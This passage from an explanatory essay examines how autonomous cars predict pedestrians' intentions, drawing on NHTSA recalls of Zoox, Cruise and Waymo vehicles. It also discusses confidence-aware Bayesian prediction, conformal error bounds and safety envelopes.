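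NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox cars contributed to four collisions by braking hard. All four involved vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), and three caused injuries. The recall covered hard braking in two situations. In one, a motorcyclist or cyclist was rapidly approaching from behind. In the other, described by Claims Journal, a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the robotaxi's light had just turned green. That cyclist might be finishing a crossing or about to start one, so the software may have overestimated the chance that the rider would move into the car's path. The motorcycle case looks more like an error about motion than about intention, since the car misjudged where the motorcycle would go.

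These crashes weaken the earlier suggestion that a car can safely use an estimate of intention if the estimate only makes the car's limits stricter. Sudden braking out of caution puts whoever is following the car at risk. Slowing early and gently would avoid most of that risk, but it requires several seconds' warning.

Zoox told NHTSA that it didn't at first consider either fault a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the collisions minor. It still filed the recall in March 2025, after updating its software. It reported no further cases after 28 April 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation. Only 258 vehicles were affected, so a long run without a repeat is weaker evidence that the fix worked than it would be for a large fleet. Like Uber's one-second delay, which was a cruder way to deal with false alarms, any such fix may also make the software brake less often for real hazards.

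### Errors about motion and perception

Several other recalls involved wrong predictions even though nobody's intention was in doubt. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco bus that had front and rear sections joined by a flexible link. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

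The rear of the bus was visible and slowing down, so a rule about following distance, applied to what the sensors detected, might have prevented the crash without any forecast. A better estimate of where the bus driver wanted to go would not have helped. Cruise updated its software two days later and said the fault would not recur. A software update ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault, which shows that a fix for one situation can cause an error in another.

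Waymo's cars made a similar mistake in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car incorrectly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

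The software misjudged the towed pickup because the pickup moved in a way that vehicles almost never do. It had no driver whose goal the software could have inferred. The second collision also shows a risk of using a shared model, since two cars running the same software are much more likely than two human drivers to misjudge the same odd sight. Waymo could correct the whole fleet with one update, but that update took from 20 December to 12 January to reach all 444 vehicles.

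Other failures happen before the system predicts anything. In May 2025, someone on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that the cars could lose track of a person lying right next to them at speeds below 0.5 m/s. Neither an intention model nor a distance limit can protect someone the system no longer detects.

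Recent recalls also include faults that have nothing to do with other people's plans. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, a Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke.

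These recalls don't show that intention errors are rare. Companies recall software when they can identify a fault, and it is harder to establish that a car misread what a person wanted than that it lost track of them. But the cases do show that an intention model addresses only some prediction failures. In Tempe, such a model would also have depended on the system recognising the pedestrian.

### Lowering confidence after a surprise

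A car can reduce the harm from a wrong goal by noticing that its predictions have stopped working. Fisac and colleagues do this by treating β as unknown. Their drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them each time the person moves:

P(β | action) ∝ P(action | β) × P(β)

Suppose the only goal listed at the kerb is the bus stop, and crossing is left out. The car has watched the woman walk steadily along the pavement, and assigns a 95% probability to β = 3 and 5% to β = 0.1, at which her steps are almost random. Then she turns towards the road. The probability of a step in that direction is 0.05 if β is 3 and 0.48 if β is 0.1, so the step makes the lower value more likely than it was before. The predicted chance of a step towards the road was 7% before she turned. It rises to 20% after one such step and 41% after two.

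The model still doesn't include crossing the road as a goal, but its forecast now covers more of the places the pedestrian might go. The method's main attraction is that it responds to any missing goal without an engineer having to think of it. But it responds late. Two one-metre steps take about 1.4 seconds at walking pace, and a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in that time, almost its whole stopping distance.

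The longer someone behaves predictably, the more surprises it takes to lower the model's confidence. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by moving the probabilities slightly back towards equal after each observation, so that older steps count for less. This makes the forecast widen sooner after a surprise, but it also somewhat lowers the model's confidence in people who really are predictable.

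In tests of the method, a simulated drone flew through each of 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with β fixed at 10, fixed at 0.05, or estimated as the person moved. In one setting, the people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew. In another, they had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. In the third, they walked to two known goals and then back to the start, which was not among the goals the drone knew.

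When the model was complete, all three versions of the drone kept similar distances and took similar times. When the model left out the coffee spill, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When the model left out a goal, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster. The recorded people could not react to the drone, and it flew at about a quarter of a metre per second, so the results are weak evidence about cars in traffic.

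The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also came too close to people avoiding the spill, even though such a low β might seem cautious. This may be because a low β spreads the person's probable position so thinly that no single spot on the drone's path exceeds the 1% limit on collision risk. A reachable set doesn't have this weakness because it contains no probabilities.

The way the drone calculates risk adds to this problem. Adding up the risk along a whole path would take too long, so the drone uses the highest risk at any single moment. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments would pass the 1% test, although the total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan before the risk becomes real. Their method guarantees a worst-case limit on how far the drone may stray from its planned path, but not on how far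 the person may stray from the forecast.

### Faster updates

Calculating a forecast for every β, goal and possible position is slow, which adds to the delay. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, March 2026) replaces this calculation with 8,192 simulated walkers, which a graphics processor moves all at the same time. Each walker starts with a goal and a value of β drawn at random according to their current probabilities, then takes random steps by the Boltzmann rule. Counting where the walkers end up gives the map of where the person may be.

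The program took 8 milliseconds to forecast ten steps ahead for one person. It took 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is the basis for the reported 300-fold speed-up. Compiling it properly for that processor cut the time to 0.23 seconds, so a fairer figure is about 29-fold. A car at 50 km/h covers 3.2 metres in 0.23 seconds and 11 centimetres in 8 milliseconds, so the gain would matter on a road. But faster computing only shortens the delay after a person has done something surprising, so if she needs two steps to reveal that she has changed her mind, the car still has to wait for both.

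Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a wheeled robot that moved at up to 1.1 m/s among as many as five people. At first, the forecasts filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious, a mild form of the freezing robot problem. The researchers solved this by making the model almost rule out fast movement by anyone the camera detected as standing still. This assumption is sensible for shoppers in front of a shelf, but it would be dangerous for the woman at the kerb, who is standing still just before she steps out. Pressure to keep a robot moving can therefore bring back the overconfidence that the method was meant to remove.

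The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and to differences between the model and real behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model did not allow for. They suggest adding methods based on reachable sets, so even developers of confidence-aware prediction see a need for a stricter safeguard beneath it.

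### Error bounds from past data

Conformal prediction puts a margin around any forecast, using only a record of how wrong similar forecasts have been. The forecast can come from inverse planning, a neural network or a constant-velocity model, and the method needs no β or list of goals.

An engineer runs the predictor on n recorded people who played no part in its training and measures the error for each. To cover a new person with probability 1 - α, the engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

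k = (n + 1) × (1 - α), rounded up

With 999 recordings and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle with that radius around the next person's predicted position and keeps out of it. The person will be inside the circle at least 95% of the time. This guarantee requires only that the new person is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning she could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sample. It holds even if the predictor is bad, though the circle will then be larger.

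The 95% is an average over everyone, so the guarantee can hold even if the circles miss the people who matter most. Suppose 989 of the 999 people did roughly what the predictor expected, with errors below 0.8 metres, and ten stepped into the road unexpectedly, with errors above 2 metres. The 95% circle misses all ten. If the engineer asks for 99%, k becomes 990, and the radius becomes the smallest of the ten large errors. Every pedestrian then gets a circle more than 2 metres in radius, so the car has to slow down beside most pavements. The circle would still have missed nine of the ten people who stepped into the road.

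Engineers can calculate separate margins for separate groups, such as people walking towards the road. This helps if they have enough recordings of each group and have chosen the right groups, but choosing them brings back part of the problem of listing goals. A forecast several seconds long also needs a margin that holds at every moment, which makes the circles larger again.

The guarantee disappears when behaviour shifts. Recordings from Toronto in daylight may say little about Delhi at night, and the car can cause a shift itself. If the margins make it drive more slowly, more people may step out in front of it, and the old errors no longer describe the new situation. An adaptive version of the method adjusts α after each forecast:

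new α = old α + γ × (target - miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 if inside, and γ sets how quickly α changes. With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers α from 0.05 to 0.031, so the next circle is larger. It then takes 19 successes to bring α back to 0.05. In the long run, the share of misses settles at the target even if people's behaviour keeps changing. But the car enlarges its margin only after a miss, and that miss could be a collision. The method can also meet its target despite several misses outside a school, if it has enough successes on a quiet road.

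### A limit that does not wait for evidence

Estimating β and adapting a margin both depend on people's recent behaviour, so both are least reliable just after that behaviour changes. This is the main argument for backing them up with a safety envelope. The planner can use its estimates to choose an efficient path, while a separate check makes sure that the car can still stop if the woman does something with an estimated probability of three in a million. Because the check doesn't use the model, it doesn't need to detect that the model has failed.

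The check still depends on detecting her, as the case of the fallen scooter rider shows, and it still reduces speed. If a designer regains some of that speed by assuming that people on the pavement will stay there, the check can fail in the same cases as the planner.

The two Zoox recalls suggest how the layers could work together. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h takes 36 metres at a gentle 2 m/s² but only 10 metres at 7 m/s². If the car estimates early that the woman may cross, it can slow gently, so the envelope doesn't have to intervene. If it underestimates that chance, the envelope can still slow the car, but only by braking hard, and a motorcyclist close behind may not be able to stop.
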